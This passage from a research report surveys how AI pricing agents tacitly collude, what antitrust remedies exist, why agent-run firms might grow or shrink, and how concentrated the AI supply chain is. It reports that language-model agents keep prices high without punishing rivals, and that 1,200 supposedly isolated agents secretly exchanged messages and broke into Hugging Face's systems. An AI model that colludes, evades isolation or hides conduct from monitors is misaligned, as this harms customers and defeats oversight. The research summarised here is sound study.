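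Mixing the models had no consistent effect. Gemini and Claude together captured 92% of the rent, more than either did among its own copies. Gemini and DeepSeek captured 73%, compared with an average of 48% in their separate markets. Claude and DeepSeek captured less together than they did separately, and the market with one firm using each of the four models captured only 2%. Mixed markets averaged 31% and unmixed ones 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for individual combinations are also uncertain. After Lee corrected for testing seven of them, only the drop in the four-model market remained significant, and only on one of two tests.

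Gemini pushed prices up but gained little from it. It always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle high. When two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, DeepSeek stopped about six cents below them, at 1.79, and that gap moved about a quarter of the monopoly rent from Gemini to DeepSeek. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded, since Claude and DeepSeek each earned more than Gemini when paired with it.

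Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, while Lee finds that differences alone don't reduce it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' goals and the information they could see, while Lee kept both the same and used models from different developers. Collusion also survived when Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, which was their closest test to Lee's. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also reports that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Using pricing software from different vendors is therefore weak protection against collusion if the products pursue long-run profit with the same data.

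Studies still disagree about how the number of sellers affects prices. Keppo's four agents set prices about 42% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In the same market, Lee's four Claude firms set them 80% of the way, and the four DeepSeek firms 24%. Whether four sellers are enough to keep prices down may depend on the model.

### High prices that nobody defends

In the textbook account, the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether pricing agents actually punish. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next price with the one that rival set in the original. A seller that cares only about today's profit would also respond to a cut by lowering its price somewhat, so only a larger reduction counts as punishment.

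Q-learning programs passed this test. They answered a rival's price cut with one about 1.3 times as large, and the firm that cut first lost money. Language models working only from a prompt mostly failed. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many agents wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

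Some of the high prices seem to be errors. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, as if the market had changed currency, six of seven sets of agents charged a different price relative to costs, although their incentives had not changed. They also weakened part of the earlier evidence that agents reward and punish each other. Fish and colleagues had observed agents following their rival's previous price, but Tran and Yu saw the same pattern in an agent that was told to care only about the current period and so had no reason to punish anyone. Tran and Yu did not retest GPT-4 or repeat the experiment with the rewritten notes.

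If no firm punishes price cuts, the next firm to make one will profit, as DeepSeek did at Gemini's expense. High prices that no firm defends should be easier to break than a true cartel's, but customers pay them until a firm makes a cut. Further training could also teach agents to defend high prices. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When copies of this model competed with each other, they kept the price high, and in four of nine training runs a 10% cut was no longer profitable. A model trained against a different rival earned the same profits without ever reacting to a cut, so an authority that looked only at prices and profits could not have told the two models apart.

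Bichler and colleagues studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competition should push prices in this market down almost to cost. Most ordinary learning programs do eventually price at that level, though it can take them millions of periods. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price each period and could see all recent prices, including their rival's. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods, and their prices moved close to cost.

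To find the reason, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market like Lee's. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. Whether the agent chose one price or a mix made little difference. Agents that saw their rival's recent prices period by period wrote about the rival in at least 96% of their notes, compared with at most 6% when prices were hidden and the history was summarised. This agrees with Keppo's result on unequal data.

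Each firm chooses how to set up its agent, and it has reasons to adopt one even if no collusion results. The agents that worked from summaries earned 71% to 72% of all profits over 2,000 periods when each competed with one of four ordinary learning programs, mostly by undercutting it. They lost most of that advantage against programs that could work out what they would have earned at every other price.

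### Petrol stations and rents

The best field evidence predates language models. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations as pricing software spread among them. According to Lee's summary, margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software had only helped a station judge its customers better, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern fits collusion, although it doesn't show whether the programs retaliated against price cuts.

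Software can also raise prices without any collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all of them charge more. A slow seller gains little from a cut that its fast rival will match within the hour. Musolff (2022) found price movements consistent with tacit collusion among Amazon sellers who use repricing software. Firms began using language-model agents too recently for any field study to have measured their effect on prices.

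Lee notes that a violation of antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States, generally requires an agreement. Two gas station owners who read each other's price boards and never undercut each other have not made one. Courts can hardly order firms to ignore prices that anyone can see, and a firm that follows its rivals' prices may simply be competing. If each firm's agent independently learns to keep prices high, the high prices can arise without anyone intending them. Lee's results also make it harder for a court to decide which firm is responsible, because the firm that raised the price gains least from it and the firm that gains most may only have followed.

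In the leading American case, renters accused dozens of corporate landlords of fixing rents through a common supplier, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal judge in Tennessee had given final approval to settlements worth about $360 million. They cover people who rented homes between October 2018 and November 2025 from landlords with a RealPage licence. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the landlords who settled deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices, and the court has not decided who was right. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether such software breaks the law.

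Governments have also brought cases. Keppo and colleagues describe the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage as targeting the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports that the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million.

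Two states have also passed laws on pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that several firms share and that use competitors' data. It forbids firms to use such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting its recommended prices. A New York law signed in October 2025 bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. Both laws are aimed at shared tools, and neither clearly covers firms that run separate agents and let them watch public prices, as in most of the experiments.

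### Bans, fines and new sellers

Telling agents not to collude is the simplest remedy, but it did not reliably reduce collusion in one experiment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared such a ban with outside enforcement in a market with two firms and two products, where each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. The firms chose how much to produce, and they colluded by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. With no rules, 50% of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. With a written ban in the prompt, 44.4% did, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it.

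For the enforcement condition, the researchers added a program that monitored the published quantities. It warned firms that appeared to be dividing the market, then fined them 35% to 100% of the period's profit, and could suspend them. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The experiment is good evidence that agents respond to fines. Because the program based its penalties on largely the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to grade collusion, the experiment is weaker evidence that agents would not collude in ways the program didn't measure.

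A written ban did work in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, where two patient GPT-5-mini agents told to avoid collusion charged 1.04, barely above cost. In Garra's experiment, a warning worked partially. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and telling them that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. The results may differ partly because the tasks differ. An agent that sets prices can obey a ban by charging less, whereas an agent in the two-product market has to recognise that specialising in what it makes cheaply could count as collusion. A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to write the ban into its prompt, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that authorities could check whether it had.

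Garra also tried a penalty that reduced a firm's reported profit by a formula's estimate of the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging. Although the agents did not know about the penalty, they raised prices only 8% of the way to the monopoly price. The ranking of these remedies is tentative because Garra tested only one model, with seven runs per condition. Real authorities would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate exactly.

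Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithms. Lee's results give little support for merely using different vendors, since Gemini and Claude colluded more with each other than with copies of themselves. Keeping competitors' data apart has better support, and the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage aims to do this. But its effect is limited in shops and at petrol stations, where rivals can notice a cut from the same posted prices that customers use to compare.

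### Market power that no firm holds alone

None of the four firms in Lee's market could charge 2.05 alone, because its customers would go elsewhere. When all four charge it, customers have no better option. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs customers 0.66 per period and earns the firms 0.48. The remaining 0.18 is lost because some people no longer buy a product they value above its cost. The firms have gained power over their customers, in Weber's sense, without merging or giving orders.

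This could be one reason why gains from better agents might last instead of being competed away. It doesn't by itself concentrate power in a single firm, because the colluding firms share the gain, and the one that does most to raise prices may get the smallest share. Money moves from many customers to the owners of a few firms, but this changes the distribution of wealth only if the high prices persist.

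High margins also attract new sellers. In Garra's experiment, a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level pushed both agents' prices below the new competitive level, a stronger effect than either the warning or the hidden penalty had. In Keppo's experiment, the third seller used the same patient agent as the other two, and the price went up. Entry therefore helps customers most when the new seller cares more about winning their business than about avoiding price competition. Entry also has to be possible. A new online shop can open within weeks, but tenants may wait years for someone to build more flats.

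## Why firms run by AI agents might grow larger

Firms that keep prices high together have to share the profit, whereas a firm that outgrows its rivals or buys them can keep it all. In 1933 the economist Frank Knight observed that the prospect of a monopoly gives every firm a strong reason to keep expanding. Economists therefore had to explain why one big firm doesn't produce everything. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh suggest that the obstacles to growth come from human nature and may not apply to AI agents.

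### What limits the size of human firms

Ronald Coase gave the best-known explanation of what limits a firm's size in 1937. A furniture maker can hire a driver or pay a haulage company for each delivery. Using a haulage company means finding one, agreeing a price and checking its work. Hiring a driver avoids much of that, but gives the manager one more person to direct. The firm stops growing when organising one more task inside costs more than buying it from someone else.

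Later economists explained why organising work gets harder as a firm grows. People communicate slowly, and the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. Much of what employees know also never makes it into a report. A shop manager may sense that her regular customers are about to leave but be unable to prove it to head office. Employees also have their own interests. Everyone notices when one person in a team of three slacks off, but hardly anyone notices in a department of three hundred. The firm can appoint supervisors, but they cost money and need supervising themselves. It can also write rules and require approvals, but these slow everyone down.

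### How agents could relax these limits

Agents can pass information to each other almost instantly, and they have no inborn dislike of work. Hadfield and Koh reason that if developers can build agents that don't shirk, a firm will need less monitoring and fewer incentives. They distinguish growth in scale, where a firm produces more of the same thing, from growth in scope, where it enters new industries.

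Scale could become more valuable because agents generate training data as they work. Suppose one kind of insurance fraud occurs once in 100,000 claims. An insurer with a million claims a year would see it about ten times a year, while one with 20,000 would see it about once every five years. The large insurer can train its agents on those cases and copy the improvement to all of them at once, whereas human claims handlers would each have to learn to spot the fraud. Better agents attract more customers, whose claims provide more training data.

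This loop stops favouring the large insurer if extra data soon stops helping, as often happens with ordinary sales forecasts. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may be different because they keep improving with more data than any human could absorb, but they do not measure this. The large insurer also loses its advantage if its software supplier learns from all its customers and sells the result to everyone, although the supplier then gains an advantage of its own.

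Firms run by AI agents could expand into a wider range of businesses for two reasons. First, an agent trained to schedule deliveries may also be good at scheduling hospital staff, so a logistics company could sell that service to hospitals. Second, agents may make it cheaper for one firm to run very different businesses. Historically, a logistics company that expanded into hospital staffing needed managers who understood both businesses, or separate management teams that could work together.

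Hadfield and Koh allow that agents may still need supervision, because they can be opaque and might cheat in ways that people can't detect. A firm with thousands of agents could therefore replace its old monitoring problem with a new one. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes such a case from security tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and exchanged 70,000 messages through it. Of these agents, 700 broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face instead of just doing their assigned tasks.

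### Coordination and the best size for a firm

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn the argument into a model that separates two abilities. Competence is how well workers do their tasks, and coordination is how well they work together. A worker here can be a person or an agent. In the paper's illustrative example, a firm with *m* workers produces, per worker,

competence × e^(1.75*m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1),

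where *c* is the workers' average coordination. The first exponential represents the gains from dividing up the work, which rise quickly and then level off. The last factor represents the difficulty of working together, which keeps growing with the firm as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1.

Competence doesn't appear in this second formula, so workers who are twice as good at their tasks produce twice as much, but the firm's best size stays the same. Better coordination increases the best size, slowly at first and then very fast. At a coordination of 0.75, which the example assigns to human specialists, the best size is 6. It is 16.5 at 0.90 and 174 at 0.99.

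Six programmers in the example produce 5.0 units each as one firm and 3.6 each alone. Twelve in one firm would produce only 4.8 each, so they do better as two firms of six. At a coordination of 1 or more, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. If agents reach that level, one giant firm ends up with almost all of any market that is large enough. Small markets can still support firms of humans, because the giant can't sell enough there to make full use of its size.

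The formula is deliberately simple, and Imas and colleagues stress that it is not a forecast. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over in practice. The model is most useful for showing which kind of AI progress would affect firm size. An agent that writes better code could let a firm do the same work with fewer people, while an agent that works better with other agents could let the firm grow.

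Agents still fall far short on this measure. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that the output of a team of agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team therefore raises its output by only about 39% to 60%. This understates the value of large teams, which can also finish sooner. In other studies that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Several of these results date from 2025, and newer agents may coordinate better. The model also implies that a small improvement near the threshold could reorganise an industry even if it hardly showed up in tests of individual agents.

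In the model, a giant firm's workforce shrinks again once its agents coordinate well enough for fewer of them to supply everything customers want. The firm keeps its market, so headcount is a poor guide to how much of the economy it controls.

### From many specialists to a few conglomerates

A different model, from *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023), explains how firms could come to span many industries. The paper uses it to study the internet conglomerates that grew by buying other companies. Each firm holds scarce capabilities, such as expertise in logistics or software design, that determine how well it competes in each market. Firms can merge and pool their capabilities, split up and divide them, or acquire capabilities that no firm yet holds. An industry structure is stable when none of these moves would be profitable.

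Chen and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm in a stable structure. As markets come to value more of the same capabilities, both limits jump. Hadfield and Koh apply this result to AI agents. If a skill learned in one industry becomes useful in many others, and holding varied capabilities together gets cheaper, an economy of many specialists could suddenly become one with a few large firms that operate across many industries.

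A simpler network than the paper's model helps explain how gradual change can have a sudden effect. Suppose there are 1,000 markets, and two markets are linked whenever the same capability is valuable in both. If the links fall at random and each market has half a link on average, the largest connected group contains well under 5% of the markets. With 1.5 links per market, it contains about 58%, and with two links about 80%. The change happens around an average of one link, where small groups start joining up faster than new ones form. A firm that can expand along the links can reach few markets before that point, but most of the economy afterwards.

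Links only create the opportunity to merge. In Chen and colleagues' model, firms merge if merging is profitable, so the result depends on capabilities being worth more combined than separate. It also depends on capabilities being scarce. If any hospital can rent an excellent scheduling agent, it has no reason to merge with a logistics company to get one. Agents could therefore make skills more transferable while removing the reason to own them.

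### Larger organisations directed by fewer people

The economist Roger Myerson similarly argues that AI could lead to a world of larger organisations directed by fewer people, by cutting the wage costs of administration. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) distinguishes "networkers", who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Networkers receive information, apply their knowledge to it and send out new information. They fill the offices of large companies and government departments, and AI can in principle learn any job that consists of exchanging digital information.

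Cheaper administration favours large organisations only if they save more than small ones, and simple arithmetic suggests they could. If each manager directs ten people, a company with 10,000 front-line workers needs 1,111 managers in four layers: 1,000 for the workers, 100 for those managers, ten for those and one at the top. If agents allow each manager to direct a hundred people, the company needs 101 managers in two layers, which reduces the cost that made its size a disadvantage. A workshop with ten workers saves nothing, because it needs one manager in either case.

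Earlier technologies affected such jobs differently. Motors replaced physical labour, while electric circuits carried information over long distances but could not interpret it, so people who could interpret it became more useful. In the twentieth century, a growing share of people worked in the networks that run large organisations. Myerson suggests that this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. He warns against relying on the history of earlier inventions because AI can do the interpreting itself and could reverse the trend.

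Myerson calls predictions of this kind informed speculation, and his argument allows for other outcomes. A company may still need people for parts of administration such as settling disputes, taking responsibility for mistakes and persuading people to accept a decision. If administration becomes cheap enough, small firms could also afford legal, accounting and planning work that only large firms could pay for before.

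### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. With shares in percent, it runs from close to 0 for a market with many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight. Imas and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 1, and in their model it approaches 1 when agents pass the coordination threshold in a very large market.

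Suppose the three supermarket chains in the invented country have 40%, 35% and 25% of sales. The index is

40² + 35² + 25² = 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450.

If the two smaller chains merge, the index rises to 40² + 60² = 5,200. The increase of 1,750 is twice the product of the merging firms' shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. The merger reduces that number from 2.9 to 1.9.

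Now suppose that none of the chains merge. Each chain replaces the 200 buyers who decide which growers get contracts with agents that follow a single purchasing policy, written by a director and four colleagues at that chain. Across the three chains, 15 people now make the decisions that 600 used to make, but the index is still 3,450. A grower who fell out with one buyer could previously try another at the same chain, whereas a change to one line of the policy can now end his sales to the whole chain.

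The index also doesn't detect conglomerates. A company with 40% of each of twenty markets adds as much to each market's index as a separate company with 40% of that market alone. If the tipping model is right, a few firms could spread across most of the economy without raising the index in any market. The index doesn't measure prices either. A market split equally among four firms has an index of 2,500 whether the firms compete or keep prices close to the monopoly level, as some of the agents in Lee's simulations did.

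Better data could show part of what the index leaves out. Imas and colleagues recommend counting both a firm's employees and the computing power it rents for its agents, and tracking what it spends on each. If a company's spending shifts from wages to computing, fewer people probably take part in its decisions, although these figures can't show who directs the agents.

### Why firms might shrink instead

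Agents could reduce both of the costs Coase compared, the cost of coordinating work inside a firm and the cost of using markets. In markets, they can find suppliers, negotiate contracts and check deliveries. Imas and colleagues mention work by Shahidi and others on a possible "Coasean Singularity", in which agents remove most of the cost of using markets. Firms would then have less reason to do work in-house.

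Suppose a company can do its own bookkeeping for $100 a day plus $20 for coordination. A specialist would charge $90, but finding, contracting and checking the specialist would cost another $35. The company does the work itself because that costs $120 instead of $125. If AI agents halve both the $20 and the $35, doing the work itself costs $110 and using the specialist costs $107.50, so the company switches to the specialist.

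This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a firm does work that a specialist could do more cheaply, contracting must cost more than coordinating the work internally, by more than the specialist's price advantage. If both costs fall by the same percentage, the difference between them shrinks, and after a large enough fall it becomes cheaper to hire the specialist. Likewise, a firm that buys something it could make more cheaply itself would start making it. Agents could therefore make some firms larger and others smaller, and would tend to move each task to whoever can do it most cheaply.

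Markets have grown at the expense of large firms before. Langlois (2003) argues in *The vanishing hand* that the big corporations that ran every stage of production suited the conditions of their time. As markets grew and institutions for trading improved, specialists took over more of the stages. Langlois expects large corporations to survive but become less important among a greater variety of firms.

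Even if firms grow larger, they may not gain power over their customers. Hadfield and Koh point out that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. A company that operates in fifty industries with 3% of each is enormous, but its customers can easily buy from someone else. According to an essay published by Competition Policy International, diversified technology companies compete with each other even when they seem to sell different products, and perhaps with firms that don't exist yet. On this view, a conglomerate's ability to enter new industries threatens the monopolies already there. That threat weakens if the same few conglomerates operate in every market and learn not to challenge each other.

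### Adoption, start-ups and firm size

Large firms use AI more than small ones. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026).

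*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure was 50% to 60%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT. The survey counts any use of AI, including a chatbot that drafts product descriptions, so it doesn't show how many firms have delegated decisions to agents.

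Even among large companies, the largest are more likely to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that public firms in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organisations. The difference was 11.3 points when firms were compared only within their own industries. But larger adopters used it less per employee, so adoption rates may overstate how much large firms have changed.

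*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that deeper adoption was more common among the larger firms in the index. Outside technology, firms with intermediate adoption had roughly 2% to 6% fewer employees than firms with minimal adoption, while those with the deepest adoption had about 20% more. These are correlations, and they may arise because being large leads firms to adopt AI. A large firm can spread the fixed cost of installing AI over more revenue, so it would adopt sooner even if AI didn't help it grow.

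Start-ups built around AI tend to be smaller than other start-ups. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared them with other start-ups of the same age and industry, using companies from the Y Combinator start-up programme and other American firms backed by venture capital. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees and flatter hierarchies, with shares of managers and entry-level workers each about 15% lower. Their valuations were comparable, which implies roughly a third more value per employee. Kim and Koning attribute much of this to start-ups that build AI into what they sell, rather than just giving their staff AI tools.

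These firms fit Imas and colleagues' picture of agents that are good at tasks but poor at coordination. They also show why headcount can mislead, since a company with 25% fewer employees and the same valuation is no smaller to its investors. But they don't show whether a start-up with few managers will later stay small, sell itself to a conglomerate or become one.

Researchers quoted in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) found that venture capitalists were backing more companies with smaller sums. They expect generative AI to create more firms but not more jobs. Americans filed a record 3.23 million business applications in the first half of 2026, 12.1% more than a year earlier, according to Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs* (2026).

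Most business applications never lead to a firm with employees. Applications totaled 501,609 in October 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* projects that 27,867 of them, about one in eighteen, will become businesses with a payroll within a year. The projection leaves out founders who work alone with agents and never hire anyone. Some of these founders could become serious competitors to large firms, but the payroll figures can't be used to tell them apart from people who filed and then did nothing.

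## Who controls the models and computers the agents depend on

A founder who works alone and a conglomerate with thousands of agents may rent the same model from the same company, and so may two principals who are bargaining with each other. In Project Deal, every buyer's and every seller's agent ran on a model from Anthropic. In the invented country, the supermarket's agent bargains for a low price for tomatoes and the grower's agent for a high one, but both would stop working if their common supplier's systems failed. The supplier collects a fee from both sides, whichever gets the better deal, so competition among the principals does not limit the power of the companies that supply them all.

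### What a supplier can do at each layer

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. At the time, the ChatGPT application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

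A chip maker can raise its prices or decide who gets scarce chips first, but it has little control over the agents that run on chips it has already sold. A cloud company rents out computers, so it can also close a customer's account. Some cloud companies compete with their own customers. Google, for example, rents computing power to other AI developers and also develops Gemini. A company in that position could give its own agents cheaper or faster service.

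A model developer's power over its customers' agents depends on how customers get access to the model. Most leading models run on computers the developer controls, and a customer's agent sends each request there. The developer can raise the price, refuse certain tasks, cut off the customer or replace the model with a new version. Unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents it, the developer can also see what the agent is working on. With an open-weight model, customers download the model's parameters and run their own copy. The developer can't withdraw, alter or monitor that copy, although the developer's training choices still shape how it behaves.

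A change in a model's behaviour could move a lot of money without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer makes its model a little more agreeable, and growers' agents concede $1 more per pallet. Over a million pallets, growers lose $1 million to the supermarkets. If the supermarkets' agents run on the same model, they may become more agreeable too and cancel out part of the loss. The growers would have trouble noticing either effect, since they see only the prices they get.

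Agents also need access to shops, payment systems and records. A marketplace that runs its own shopping agent could block rival agents, charge them for each request or show them fewer products. It could also deliver offers from its own sellers slightly earlier. That would have been very effective against the agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, which strongly favoured the first offer they received.

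### Concentration from models to minerals

Akimitsu's study *Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration in each layer of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The figures are as of July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
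| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% (one company) | at least 7,400 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

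Akimitsu gives only a market share for AI chips, but a share of 86% contributes about 7,400 to the index by itself. The figure for models probably understates concentration. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the user selects, so it covers people who can switch easily and leaves out companies that buy directly from a developer. When developers are grouped by home country instead of counted as separate firms, the index for models was about 5,539 in the first part of 2026, up from 2,977 three years earlier, because almost all the developers are American or Chinese.

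Suppliers of raw materials have little power over the price of a finished chip. If a metal makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost and its price triples, the chip costs only 0.2% more. But without the metal, nobody can make the chip. China began requiring licences to export gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

Much of this concentration comes from investment rather than geology. China holds only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Existing bauxite and zinc plants could yield about five times current gallium production if their owners added recovery equipment. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, so a new producer would need some assurance against being undercut in the same way.

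The most concentrated layers give their owners blunt power. A government that controls gallium can slow down a whole industry, but it can't make a supermarket's agent offer growers less. A model developer can influence an agent's individual decisions, but it faces more competitors than any supplier further up the chain. Economists and lawyers disagree about how long that competition will last.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

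Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several can. Training a model is expensive but running it is cheap, so the average cost of a request falls as more customers share the cost of training. One company can also develop several models more cheaply than several companies can develop one each, and newcomers have trouble getting enough data, computing power and skilled staff. Vipra and Korinek expected network effects to add to the leaders' advantage. Narechania describes the same kind of data loop that could favour a large insurer, in which the first product on the market collects newer and more relevant data than its rivals. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models.

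In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond mainly to Narechania and Sitaraman, but most of their points apply equally to Vipra and Korinek. Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small compared with the market. By their rough figures, a leading model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for all its users, and bring in more than $10 billion.

On these figures, one company could serve the whole market for $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and served half the customers would spend $7 billion, or 17% more. The market would still be a natural monopoly by the strict definition, but customers might be willing to pay 17% more to have a choice. If training cost as much as running the model, the second company would add 50%. The dispute is largely about how big the fixed costs are, and $1 billion is probably too low. Goldstein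 and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies are losing money, which they attribute mostly to spending on research and growth. But a rival that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for research too.

Their second argument is that following the leading developer is cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in 2024. V3 clearly outperformed GPT-4, the best model of 2023, on which OpenAI had spent more than $100 million. The $5 million excludes DeepSeek's research costs, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now build on that research without paying for it.

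The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, and has found that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. Suppose both trends continue and the leader is spending $1 billion on its newest model. Its model from eight months ago cost $500 million, and a follower could now match it for $250 million. A follower sixteen months behind would need only about $63 million. Following is much cheaper than leading, but its cost also rises. After two more years, the leader would be spending $8 billion, and a follower eight months behind would need $2 billion. Fewer companies could afford that unless revenue grew as quickly.

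Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data matters much. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires good environments, and too much training on users' approval can make a model worse, as OpenAI found with a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. The argument is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It may take a year to learn whether an agent handled a supplier well, and if a company had records of a million such relationships, its rivals couldn't easily reproduce them. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again as developers train models for a wider range of work, but they think the evidence for this is weak.

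Even if a few companies had market power, Goldstein and Salib would leave them alone for now. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to need new ideas but not so much that they can't profit from them. Patents rest on the same reasoning. In AI, a leader can charge high prices for a few months until others catch up, and then needs a better model to charge them again. Goldstein and Salib think today's level of concentration might be close to ideal.

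The market has developed partly as each side expected. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear leader. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have frontier models and the lead has changed several times, so no monopoly has formed. But Vipra and Korinek named these same three companies as the main players in 2023, and they allowed for a market with a few leading producers instead of one. Both papers describe a few companies at the frontier and many close behind, and three years is too short to show whether the leaders' position is permanent.

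Prices support Goldstein and Salib's argument. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens, the small units of text that developers charge for, while its more capable successor GPT-5 cost $1.25 when it came out in August 2025. The saving per job may be smaller, because if an agent reads eight times as much text to do a job, the job costs as much as before. Open-weight models also hold prices down. The best are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, much as Goldstein and Salib describe. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

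A cheap model that is a few months old limits what the leading companies can charge for ordinary work, but it is less help to a grower whose agent has to bargain against the newest model. If developers keep their best models for themselves, the gap between those and the cheap models is larger than it looks, and it could grow if the unreleased models speed up the developers' own research.

Suppliers could also be powerful while charging low prices. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and together have automated about 6% of the world economy. Competition keeps their profit margins at around 1%, and wealth inequality falls, but Goldstein and Salib still call the companies immensely powerful. Even with such thin margins, a company could decide which tasks millions of agents refuse to do.

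### Who controls a supplier

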